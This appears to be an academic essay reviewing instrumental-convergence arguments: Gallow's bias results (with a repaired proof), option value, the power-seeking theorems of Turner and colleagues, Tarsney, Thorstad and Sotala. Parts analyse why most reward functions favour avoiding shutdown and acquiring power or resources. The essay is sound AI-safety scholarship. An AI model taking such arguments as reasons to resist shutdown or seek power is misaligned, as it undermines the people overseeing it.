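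Act 1 is best if its expected utility is higher than that of act 2 and also higher than that of act 3. Each of these has a probability of one half, but they tend to occur together, because both are more likely when the agent values act 1 highly. Let σ<sub>1</sub>², σ<sub>2</sub>² and σ<sub>3</sub>² be the three variances. The correlation between act 1's lead over act 2 and its lead over act 3 is

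ρ = σ<sub>1</sub>² / √((σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>²)(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>3</sub>²)) = 1/√(1.5 × 1.1) ≈ 0.778.

The probability that two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, which here is about 39%. The same calculation for the other acts gives the rest of the table.

| Act | Equally likely worlds | ‖*P*‖ | ρ | Chance of being best | Chance of being worst | Chance of being in between |
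|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.778 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.707 | 0.527 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 27% | 27% | 46% |

Gallow's own illustration, with three other distributions, gives chances of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Each act is worst as often as it is best, since reflecting the desires about μ reverses the ranking. Agents that choose act 1 do so because they like the world it leads to, and just as many agents rank it last because they dislike that world, so the bias isn't a preference for predictability. It also isn't a kind of risk aversion, because *D* already measures utility and each agent chooses the act with the highest average.

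It also doesn't show that an agent would give anything up for predictability. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing many agents would pursue power doesn't show how far they would go to get it. Most people want some money, he notes, but far fewer would rob a bank to get it.

### A gap in the published proof

Gallow's proof of Proposition 4 contains a mistake, although the result is correct for three or more acts. Let *k*<sub>*i*</sub> be the value of ‖*P*‖ for act *i*, and let *x* be the number of standard deviations by which the expected utility of act 1 exceeds μ. The probability that act 1 is best is

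∫ φ(*x*) × ∏ Φ(*k*<sub>1</sub>*x*/*k*<sub>*i*</sub>) d*x*,

with the integral taken over all *x* and the product over all the other acts. Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is less than *z*. Each factor in the product is the chance that act 1 beats one particular rival.

Gallow argues that the integral increases with *k*<sub>1</sub> because every factor does, but the factors increase only when *x* is positive. When *x* is negative, increasing *k*<sub>1</sub> puts act 1 further below the average, and every factor gets smaller. The argument also gives the wrong result for two acts. It implies that the more predictable act is more likely to be chosen, but by Proposition 3, its chance is one half.

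Pairing each positive *x* with −*x* repairs the proof. The density φ is the same at both points, and Φ(−*z*) = 1 − Φ(*z*). If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> stands for Φ(*k*<sub>1</sub>*x*/*k*<sub>*i*</sub>), the probability becomes

∫ φ(*x*) × [∏ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + ∏ (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)] d*x*, over positive *x* only.

Every *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is now more than one half and increases with *k*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose one of them rises slightly while the others stay the same. The first product goes up by that amount times the product of the other *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the second goes down by that amount times the product of the other (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>). The increase is larger than the decrease because each of the other *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is larger than 1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. The bracket therefore grows with *k*<sub>1</sub>, and so does the probability.

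With only two acts, there is a single *p*, and the bracket is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 for any *k*<sub>1</sub>. The probability is then one half, which agrees with Proposition 3. Proposition 4 should therefore require at least three acts.

### How large the bias can be

Propositions 3 and 5 limit how likely an agent is to choose any particular act. Under Proposition 5, an agent with randomly sampled desires facing a grand-world decision with *n* acts chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. The act has an even chance of beating each rival, and if it beats some of them, its expected utility is probably high, which makes it more likely to beat the rest. In the example, act 3 is best 27% of the time, just above the minimum. If it could lead to many more worlds, its expected utility would almost always be close to μ,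 and it would be best only when both rivals were below average.

Proposition 3 implies that an act has at most a one-half chance of being best, since it has only an even chance of beating any one rival. A single certain act among very uncertain ones comes close to that limit. Suppose act 1 leads to one world for certain, while acts 2 and 3 each lead to a hundred equally likely worlds. Act 1 is then best about 48% of the time, and the other two about 26% each. As acts 2 and 3 spread over more worlds, act 1's chance of being best approaches 50%, because both rivals are then worth almost exactly μ. Act 1 is therefore best if the agent likes its world more than average and worst otherwise.

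The bias is much stronger when there are many acts of each kind. With one certain act and one ten-world act, each is best half the time. With ten of each, one of the certain acts is best about 97% of the time. With a hundred of each, a ten-world act is best less than once in a million draws. This happens because the values of the certain acts are spread more than three times as widely, and the highest of a hundred values depends heavily on their spread.

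Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". He says that people who choose a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still not at all likely to pick it. Similarly, each of the hundred certain acts has only about a 1% chance of being best, but an observer could still predict with great confidence that the agent would choose one of them. The warning therefore applies to particular acts, but not necessarily to predictable acts as a class.

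### When similar worlds have similar values

These figures depend on the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Several readers of the draft objected to this assumption, and one suggested using a Gaussian process instead, which is a way of drawing a random function so that similar inputs get similar values. For example, a customer who loves the tea she gets by pressing "tea" will probably also love tea she gets by luck.

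Correlated values can make the bias stronger. In the vending machine example, let *r* be the correlation between the value of choosing a drink and the value of getting the same drink by luck, and keep all the other values independent. The random button is best 18.5% of the time if *r* is 0, 12.5% if *r* is 0.5, about 3.6% if *r* is 0.9, and never if *r* is 1, as in the small-world version. The lower bound of 12.5% from Proposition 5 therefore fails when *r* is more than 0.5.

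Correlations can also make the bias almost disappear. Suppose the worlds that might follow a given act resemble one another, so that the values of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The variance for act 3 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 instead of 0.1, and the variance for act 2 is 0.95. Acts 1, 2 and 3 have a 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% chance of being best. Act 3 still has ten possible outcomes, but an agent would care much less about which one it got.

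An act's overall uncertainty therefore matters less than whether it leaves open anything the agent is likely to care about. If agents mostly care about a few broad features of the world, there might still be a bias towards acts that settle those features, even if those acts leave many other details to chance. We can't identify such acts from ‖*P*‖, because it treats all differences between worlds alike.

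Proposition 3 can hold without independence. The argument for it requires only that reflected desires be as probable as the originals, which is still true when the values of similar worlds are correlated and normally distributed with the same mean.

### Dividing up the whole of history

The value of ‖*P*‖ also depends on how finely one divides possibilities into worlds. Suppose the single world that follows act 1 comes in twenty equally likely versions, which differ in the position of a grain of sand. If each version counts as a separate world with an independent value, the variance for act 1 falls from 1 to 0.05, and act 1 changes from the act that leaves the least to chance to the one that leaves the most.

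Dividing every world into the same number of equally likely parts would not change the agent's probable choices, because every ‖*P*‖ would shrink by the same factor. But some acts may leave more details open than others. Gallow's complete histories are a natural place to stop dividing, though they include many details that few agents would care about.

Because worlds are complete histories, the bias concerns how predictable the whole of history is if the agent performs the act, which can differ from how predictable the agent's surroundings are. The two agree in the case of the woman with the keys. The two possible outcomes of her day have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 if she uses the hook, and 0.95 and 0.05 if she doesn't. Considering only those outcomes, ‖*P*‖ is 0.990 with the hook and 0.951 without it. If the rest of history is independent of her keys, and has the same probabilities whether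 or not she uses the hook, it multiplies both figures by the same factor. Using the hook then leaves less to chance, since ‖*P*‖ is about 1.04 times as high with it as without it.

However, an act that makes the agent's surroundings more predictable can make the rest of history less predictable. Suppose a plant breeder builds a greenhouse to keep the temperature around her seedlings steady. She uses it to develop new varieties that nobody could have foreseen, and growers plant them all over the world. Building the greenhouse may therefore leave more of history to chance than keeping the plot empty would.

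Gallow also suggests that some items on Bostrom's list could leave more to chance. An agent that enhances its own cognition may be unable to foresee what it will choose afterwards. A novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying. Gallow is equally cautious about whether removing humans would leave less to chance. An argument that agents with random goals will stabilise their surroundings would therefore need a further premise linking stable surroundings to a more predictable history.

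### Equal averages and symmetric values

The assumption that every world has the same expected value may be appropriate for an observer who knows nothing about the agent's desires, but even slight knowledge of them can outweigh the bias. Suppose the observer has reason to think the ten worlds that might follow act 3 are on average half a standard deviation better, perhaps because the other two acts take effort most agents would rather avoid. The chance that act 3 is best then rises from 27% to about 52%.

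Such differences matter more when every act leaves a lot to chance. If an act could lead to any of a million equally likely histories, the standard deviation of its expected utility is only σ/1000. If one of two such acts has an average advantage of σ/100, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Real acts probably have far more than a million possible consequences, so very small differences in average value could decide most choices. Gallow would reply that an observer who accepts the orthogonality thesis isn't entitled to assume even small differences. But then the result applies only to agents whose desires the observer knows nothing about.

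Dropping the assumption of symmetric values can reverse the bias. Acts 1, 2 and 3 can between them lead to thirteen worlds. Suppose the agent values exactly one of these worlds and is indifferent among the rest, and that each is equally likely to be the one it values. The agent chooses whichever act might lead to that world, so it chooses act 1 with probability 1/13, act 2 with probability 2/13 and act 3 with probability 10/13. It is therefore ten times as likely to choose act 3, which leaves the most to chance, as act 1, whose outcome is certain.

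Suppose instead that the agent hates exactly one world and is indifferent among the others. It avoids the act that might lead to that world and picks at random between the other two. Its chances of choosing acts 1, 2 and 3 are then about 46%, 42% and 12%.

Both kinds of agent come close to meeting Tarsney's conditions for random goals. He requires that any assignment of utilities to outcomes be as likely as any rearrangement of the same utilities, and that every range of assignments have a nonzero probability. Reserving a very small probability for all other goals meets the second condition. He doesn't require the utilities to be symmetric about an average. Whether unknown goals favour predictable acts therefore depends partly on whether such goals tend to make a few worlds excellent or a few terrible, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle that.

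Gallow answered doubts about the sampling by asking which distribution he should use instead. He said that his assumptions about rationality were standard and that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who claims that "most" goals would lead to a certain kind of behaviour, since that claim has no definite meaning without a distribution.

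Another reader thought this was the trouble with such claims. They said the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one produced by the way people actually train AI systems. They compared arguments that ignore the training process to a misuse of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Some people conclude from the theorem that efficient learning must be impossible, but the problems learners actually face are not a random selection of all possible problems. If the reader is right, Gallow's results show what follows when goals are sampled at random, and they predict an actual agent's behavior only if its goals came from a similar process.

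### Does a one-off choice miss the point?

A reader in the discussion also objected that the model leaves out what instrumental convergence is about. The reader pointed out that agents are supposed to seek resources and technology to be in a better position later, and a single choice has no later stage. In this reader's view, the paper's one-off decisions don't include acts that resemble gathering resources or improving technology.

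Gallow replied that he was trying to prove results about every decision, so he didn't need to model those acts in particular. He had started with one-off choices because they were easier, and later extended the results to sequences. An agent that settles on a whole contingency plan at the start and keeps to it is in effect making a one-off choice among plans, so Propositions 3, 4 and 5 apply to its plans.

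The reader accepted this but thought that Gallow had drawn the wrong conclusion from Proposition 3. Suppose one plan consists of a million small changes to the world, and another begins by improving the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Proposition 3 implies that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either plan to the other. But even if this is true of every pair of plans, almost every optimal plan could begin by improving technology.

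These claims are compatible. In the earlier example of a hundred certain acts and a hundred ten-world acts, either act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, but the best act overall is almost always a certain one. Proposition 3 alone therefore can't show that random agents have no tendency to seek technology, resources or predictability. One would also have to know how many plans of each kind there are and how widely their expected utilities vary.

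The reader proposed a world described by a thousand numbers, which an agent could adjust over a million steps. Technology would let it make larger adjustments, and the agent's utility function would be random but would give similar values to similar states. The reader expected most agents in this world to acquire technology early and use it later. Gallow replied that more plans might begin with an act that opens up further choices, which would favour such acts, but he thought those plans would also be less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. The reader then suggested removing both effects by making the world deterministic and giving the agent the same number of options whether or not it improved its technology. Technology would then affect only the size of the changes the agent could make, so predictability could not explain a preference for it.

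## Keeping options open over a series of choices

Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, and that they also tend to choose acts that give them more choices later. This second bias appears only when an agent makes several choices in a row, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make such a series of choices.

### Sophisticated and resolute agents

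On the orthodox view, a rational agent is sophisticated, which means it works backwards. It predicts what it will do at the last stage, given what it will know by then, and takes that prediction for granted when it chooses at the stage before. A resolute agent instead picks the best contingency plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a later step no longer maximises expected utility.

The two usually act alike. Suppose the woman with the keys decides in the morning to go next door if she is locked out. If she is locked out that evening, going next door is still her best act, so she does it whether or not she feels bound by her plan. In general, the best plan stays best at every stage for an expected-utility maximiser that has stable desires and updates its probabilities in the standard way, as long as nothing else depends on what it is going to do.

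Gallow's case *Pay for Ignorance* breaks that last condition. An agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. At stage 1 it can hand over 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 it can hand over one or none. Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong studied the agent's program and gave the agent 100 paperclips if the prediction was that it would hand one over at stage 2. The predictor will reveal the prediction before stage 2 unless the agent hands over the 90 paperclips at stage 1. The agent knows all of this. Its final totals are as follows.

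| What the agent hands over | Predicted to hand over 1 | Predicted to hand over none at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90, then 1 | 9 | −91 |
| 90, then none | 10 | −90 |
| None, then 1 | 99 | −1 |
| None, then none | 100 | 0 |

The agent is an evidential decision theorist, so it picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had picked. If it is resolute, it plans to keep the 90 and hand over the single paperclip whatever it hears. The predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with 99.

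A sophisticated agent can't rely on itself to carry out that plan. Once it knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip just leaves it with one fewer, so it would refuse. The predictor would have foreseen this, and the agent would end up with nothing. If the agent doesn't know the prediction, handing over the paperclip is good news, because it indicates that the agent already has the 100. It would hand one over and finish with 100 − 91 = 9. Since 9 is better than 0, the sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

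The agent in this example foresees the whole game, and planning uses none of its resources, yet it ends up with 90 fewer paperclips than the resolute agent. It would therefore trade up to 90 paperclips for a way to bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. So an agent can have an instrumental incentive to commit to a contingency plan even when planning uses no resources. This incentive is narrow because it depends here on someone else having predicted the agent's choice.

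Good's theorem about free information still holds, because it assumes that looking doesn't affect the states that matter, and for this agent, hearing the prediction is correlated with not having the 100 paperclips. A causal decision theorist wouldn't hand over anything at either stage, because the predictor has already acted. Gallow says he could make the same points about causal decision theorists, but he would need a different game.

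### Take or Wait?

In another of Gallow's cases, *Take or Wait?*, an agent is offered one prize a day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are *n* prizes, the agent knows what they all are, and it has to take the last one if it gets that far. It cares only about which prize it gets and when.

A resolute agent has *n* plans to choose from, one for each prize. Every plan has a certain outcome, so none leaves more to chance than another. If an observer samples the agent's desires normally, each plan is equally likely to be best. Only one plan is to take the first prize on the first day, so the agent takes it with probability 1/*n* and otherwise waits. With a hundred prizes, it waits with probability 99%.

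A sophisticated agent waits just as often. It predicts that waiting will get it whichever later prize it likes best, so it compares the first prize with that one. The first prize has an even chance of beating any one of the others, but only a 1/*n* chance of beating them all. Gallow notes that in other decisions the bias may not be equally strong for the two kinds of agent.

The agent may also be willing to give something up in order to wait. If there are ten prizes and their values have a standard deviation of σ, the agent's favourite is worth about 1.54σ more than the first prize on average. The bias towards leaving less to chance gave the agent no such reason to give anything up.

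### When more options leave more to chance

In *Take or Wait?* the later prizes are as certain as the first. In other decisions, later prizes are often less certain, because a path with more choices gives more opportunities for things to turn out unexpectedly. The bias towards keeping options open then conflicts with the bias towards leaving less to chance, as Gallow pointed out in reply to his reader.

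For example, suppose an agent can go left and choose one of three guaranteed prizes, or go right and choose one of several lotteries, each with ten equally likely worlds as outcomes. If all the worlds are different and the observer samples the agent's desires from a normal distribution, the chances are roughly as follows:

| Lotteries on the right | Agent goes left | Agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
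| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 61% |

Either the bias toward keeping options open or the bias toward predictability can be stronger, depending on the choices available. With ten lotteries on the right and three certain prizes on the left, two-thirds of agents go left, even though ten of the thirteen plans begin by going right. Most agents go right only when there are more than a hundred lotteries. If there were only one prize on the left, agents would go right at least half the time however uncertain the lotteries were, because no single plan has more than an even chance of being best.

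### Choices the agent may never reach

Gallow also warns that a bias towards acts that allow more choices can lead an agent to risk its life, because such acts need not guarantee those choices. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the contingency plans begin by playing, so a resolute agent equally likely to choose any plan will probably play.

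We can measure this effect by drawing the value of each possible history from a normal distribution, where a history records how many times the agent plays and whether it dies. If the game allows one round of roulette, the agent plays half the time. If it allows two, the agent plays in the first round about 64% of the time. As the number of possible rounds grows, this figure levels off at about three-quarters, rather than approaching 100% as it would in *Take or Wait?*, because the agent is less and less likely to survive to make the later choices.

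Gallow says that a sophisticated agent would take the safe option more often than a resolute one. This difference depends on his assumption that the resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan. If both agents care only about which history results, they take the safe option equally often, since nobody is predicting them and their desires don't change.

### Option value in economics

Economists have a different argument for keeping options open, which applies when an agent expects to learn something. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar one the same year.

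Suppose a town can build houses on a meadow, which would be worth 60. The meadow contains a rare plant, and leaving it alone would be worth 100 if the plant turns out to have a medical use and 0 if it doesn't. The two possibilities are equally likely, so leaving the meadow alone is worth 50 on average, and building looks better. But a laboratory will report on the plant next year, and a year's delay would reduce the value of the houses only to 56. If the town waits, its expected utility is

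0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56 = 78.

Waiting is better than building now by 18, even though the town is not risk-averse. Henry argued that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages, as in the comparison of 60 with 50, will make irreversible choices too readily.

The result depends both on building being irreversible and on the town learning from the report. If no report were coming, waiting would get the town at most 56, so it should build now. It should also build now if it could later remove the houses and restore the meadow without loss. It would keep the houses if the plant was useless and restore the meadow otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80.

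David Kreps studied the same kind of preference in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Someone who books a restaurant today for next week might prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with either alone, although she will order only one. Kreps gave conditions under which a person ranks menus as if she were unsure what she would want later. In that case the value of a menu *M* is

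*U*(*M*) = Σ max<sub>*x* in *M*</sub> *u*(*x*, *s*), summed over the possible later tastes *s*,

where *u*(*x*, *s*) is the value of dish *x* to someone with taste *s*, weighted by how likely she is to have that taste.

An observer who predicts what an agent will do in *Take or Wait?* also considers which item on a menu is best for each of many possible tastes. But the observer is uncertain about the agent's tastes, while the agent knows from the start that it wants, for example, the fifth prize. It would give something up to be able to wait for that prize, but nothing to keep the sixth available. The town, in contrast, gives up some of the value of its houses to preserve an option it may never use. A spare set of keys is more like the meadow than the fifth prize, since the woman pays for it without knowing whether she will need it. So a tendency among random agents to keep options open does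 not by itself give any of them a reason to prepare fallback plans, unless they expect to learn something that would change their choice.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about options in reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by rewarding them, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The theorems apply to a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's act. Each state gives a reward, and later rewards may count for less. The agent can see which state it is in and follows an optimal policy.

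They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward from following the best policy, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed. The average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

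The theorems concern what "most" reward functions favour. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They say that most reward functions favour an act if at least as many of these shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. For example, consider a version of *Take or Wait?* with three prizes, in which the video-game character Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in only two of the six orders, so most of them favour staying alive.

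Their general result is that if the futures open to an agent after one act include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, most reward functions favour the act with more futures. The result assumes that the agent can't reach either set of futures in any other way. For an agent that cares about its average reward over unlimited time, we need only compare the places where it could end up for good. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if there are several other places to end up.

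These theorems don't settle the conflict between having more options and leaving less to chance. The three certain prizes on the left have no relabelled copies among the lotteries on the right, so the theorems don't apply to that choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to meet. They also describe an environment in which a more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a few reward functions that benefit greatly from a state can raise its power even if most don't benefit at all.

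Alexander Turner later criticized how the theorems treat rewards. In May 2023, he wrote that his earlier post on these results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. He said the post gave an unrealistic account of what reward functions do in training, and that follow-up work was more realistic about this.

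That follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It calls a way of making decisions retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single shuffle of its settings turns every case in which it favours the first set into one in which it favours the second. An agent that picks death whatever its settings isn't retargetable, but an agent that learns by trial and error can be. If each setting that favours the first set can be shuffled into *n* different settings that favour the second, and no two settings share a shuffled version, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

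Whether most settings favour keeping options open depends on what the settings reward. Turner and Tadepalli consider the start of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible moves, and suppose that every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. Most settings that assign rewards to the moves themselves favour one of the four fatal moves, but most that assign rewards to what happens later favour climbing down, because many more outcomes are possible if the player survives. They also argue that a program must be able to reach the extra outcomes before its settings can direct it there. The learning algorithm DQN never got out of the game's first room, so no choice of item rewards could make it seek treasure elsewhere.

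### Can agents' options be ranked?

Tarsney asks whether there is a general way to tell which of two positions gives an agent more options. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. He doesn't assume that goals take the form of rewards for states. He considers four ways in which one range could be wider than another, and asks how often an agent with random goals would choose the wider one.

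| The wider range contains | Result for random agents |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other range, and at least one more | More likely to choose it |
| Every lottery in the other range, with room to spare in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the other range, and at least one more lottery | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the other range, with room to spare in every direction | More likely to choose it |

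Money or energy that would help an agent with whatever it wanted might give it "room to spare in every direction". If the agent also kept every lottery it could already choose, it would accept at least a small risk of a worse outcome to get into that position.

An additional option doesn't always make random agents more likely to choose a path. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with A and B swapped, and the second is the additional option. With or without the second lottery, agents that prefer A to B go up and those that prefer B to A go down. The two groups are equally likely, so the additional lottery doesn't change the odds.

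Tarsney also proves that no ranking of every possible position can correctly predict which positions random agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, valuing one outcome at 0 and the others at 1, does better in the first position (1 versus 5/6) because it can rule out the worst outcome. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, does better in the second (1/2 versus 1/3) because it can make the best outcome more likely.

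Real choices usually involve giving something up, so one range of lotteries rarely includes another. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in some cases, but that this fact may not help much in predicting behaviour. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of being able to bring about almost any outcome they like, since nearly all goals would favour having that ability.

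### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to drawing conclusions about real agents from counts of shuffled rewards. An agent maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs about what is rewarding, so it has no reason to care what it would do if its rewards were shuffled. The counts matter only if the agent's designers could easily have given it one of the shuffled goals, and he thinks this needs an argument. For example, someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most shuffles of the true moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

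Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If agents would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, counting states doesn't predict behaviour. If agents would go in, designers have a simple way to make them harmless.

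The dilemma is less damaging if agents value similar states similarly but not identically. Suppose *Take or Wait?* has a hundred prizes. The value of the first is independent of the rest, and the values of any two of the other 99 have a correlation of 0.9. The agent then takes the first prize about 28% of the time, compared with 1% if all the values are independent and 50% if the last 99 are all worth the same to it. So random agents still tend to choose whatever leaves them more options, but the tendency is much weaker when those options resemble one another.

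## Costly planning and the incentive to simplify the environment

All the agents discussed so far work out their best act instantly and without effort. The driver never has to study a map, and Gallow's agents compare a hundred lotteries as easily as two. If thinking takes time or computing power, an agent may have another reason to want an orderly environment, because it would have less to work out. Sotala argues that this reason applies to almost any goal, and so proposes that simplifying the environment is a convergent instrumental goal.

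### Sotala's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. The more interacting parts an environment has, the harder it is to predict.
2. Prediction uses computing resources, so an agent needs fewer of them in a simpler environment.
3. An agent with almost any goal has some other use for the resources it saves.

Sotala illustrates the first step by comparing chess with Go, which is harder because it has more possible moves and because a single stone can change the game in ways that are difficult to foresee. He implies the last step when he remarks that simplifying the environment could count as part of cognitive enhancement or of resource acquisition, both of which are on Bostrom's list.

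An environment is much harder to learn when its parts interact. If each of ten switches in a room works its own lamp, an agent only has to learn two facts about each switch, or twenty in all. If the effect of each switch depends on the positions of all the others, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations to learn. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill describe environments that divide into independent parts, like the room with separate lamps. An agent can solve the whole problem by solving each part separately, as long as it can leave a finished part alone while it works on the rest.

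Having many parts can even make a system easier to predict if the parts don't interact. An insurer with 10,000 customers whose claims are independent can forecast its total claims with a much smaller percentage error than an insurer with ten. So the first step is plausible for parts that affect both one another and something the agent cares about, but not for complexity in general.

The second step is hard to deny for any real agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment and could model every detail of it. An agent that is part of its environment must leave things out, because its model has to fit inside that environment.

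However, an agent doesn't always need to predict far ahead. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. Similarly, Young and Pugeault (2026) report in *GIFT* that neural-network control programs that learn from rewards perform well at difficult control tasks, but their long-term behaviour is often chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different course later. Young and Pugeault regard this as a defect and propose a method for removing it, because real-world users often need guarantees. Their finding suggests that an agent can learn to do well without making its own future easy to foresee.

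Even if all three steps are correct, the conclusion needs two more assumptions. Simplifying has to save more resources than it uses, and the simpler environment has to be about as good for the agent in other respects. The driver with two roads would lose 20 a day if the council made the traffic uniform, which may outweigh the trouble of checking the roads. Sotala partly allows for this by saying that the agent simplifies its environment "in a way that aligns with your goals". But this qualification makes his claim harder to test, because whenever an agent doesn't simplify something, one can say that simplifying it wouldn't have suited the agent's goals.

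### Testing the examples

One way to test Sotala's examples is to ask whether the agent would do the same thing if thinking took no time or effort. If it would, the example is not evidence that agents simplify their environments to reduce the thinking they have to do.

Sotala's first example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's leading players. He says that such programs give up expected points by making moves that simplify the game and make it easier to compute. When a commenter asked whether anyone had observed this, he replied that he had seen people give it as the reason AlphaGo tended to win by narrow margins, but that he had no source he could cite formally. A simpler explanation is that AlphaGo's designers trained it to win, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by twenty. It would therefore have given up points for even a slightly better chance of winning,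 whether or not the resulting position was easier to compute.

Sotala also mentions people who buy insurance knowing it will lower their expected wealth. The commenter thought risk aversion could fully explain this, and suggested that it also explains people's general dislike of change, since a change from tolerable conditions may be more likely to do harm than good. Sotala accepted these points. A risk-averse person with unlimited time to think would still buy insurance, so the example doesn't show that people seek predictability to make planning easier.

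Heated buildings also fail the test, since people would want to be warm no matter how easily they could think. The stable internal state of the human body fails it too. Sotala suggests that this stability reduced the number of possibilities evolution had to search through, but the body's chemistry, like the medicine in the clinic's store, also works best within a narrow range of temperatures.

The best example comes from programming. Programmers write layers of code that hide the details of the layers below, so they have less to keep in mind. These layers often don't make the program faster, and sometimes make it slower. A programmer who could easily keep every detail in mind would have much less use for them.

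The commenter objected more generally that habits and conventions reduce overhead, so the proposed goal is just part of a wider drive for efficiency. This classification seems right, and Sotala had already classed simplification under broader goals. But the proposal still has content, since saving fuel is also a kind of efficiency and gives drivers reason to do particular things.

An agent can have a reason to change its surroundings that it would not have if thinking took no time or effort, even if it isn't risk-averse and the change doesn't make any outcome better or more likely. But it can also save thought by writing notes, following a rough rule, getting a faster computer or accepting slightly worse decisions. So even if almost every agent has reason to economise on thinking, it might be false that almost every agent has reason to do so by simplifying its environment. Gallow found the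 same gap between what is useful and what is rational to pursue.

### Earlier work on stabilising

Researchers in automated planning had studied the practical side of the question more than twenty years earlier. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) examined machine learning's common assumption that the world is stable enough for learning to be useful. He agreed that it usually is, but argued that people have often imposed the regularity that looks natural, to make learning and planning easier. He outlined several classes of stability, ways to increase each one, and the trade-offs involved. Hammond and Converse then presented the idea as an engineering argument about how to build agents that will act in the same world for a long time.

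Hammond, Converse and Grass developed it further in *The stabilization of environments* (1995). They describe six kinds of stability in a passage that Sotala quotes at length. The examples in the table are theirs, except for the one about milk.

| What is stable | Example | What the agent no longer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Clean glasses always go back to the same place | Where to look |
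| Schedule | Dinner is at the same time every day | How to fit other things around a moving dinner |
| Availability of resources | Someone buys milk before it runs out | Whether there is any milk |
| Goals satisfied together | Residents check their mail on the way into the building | When to make a separate trip |
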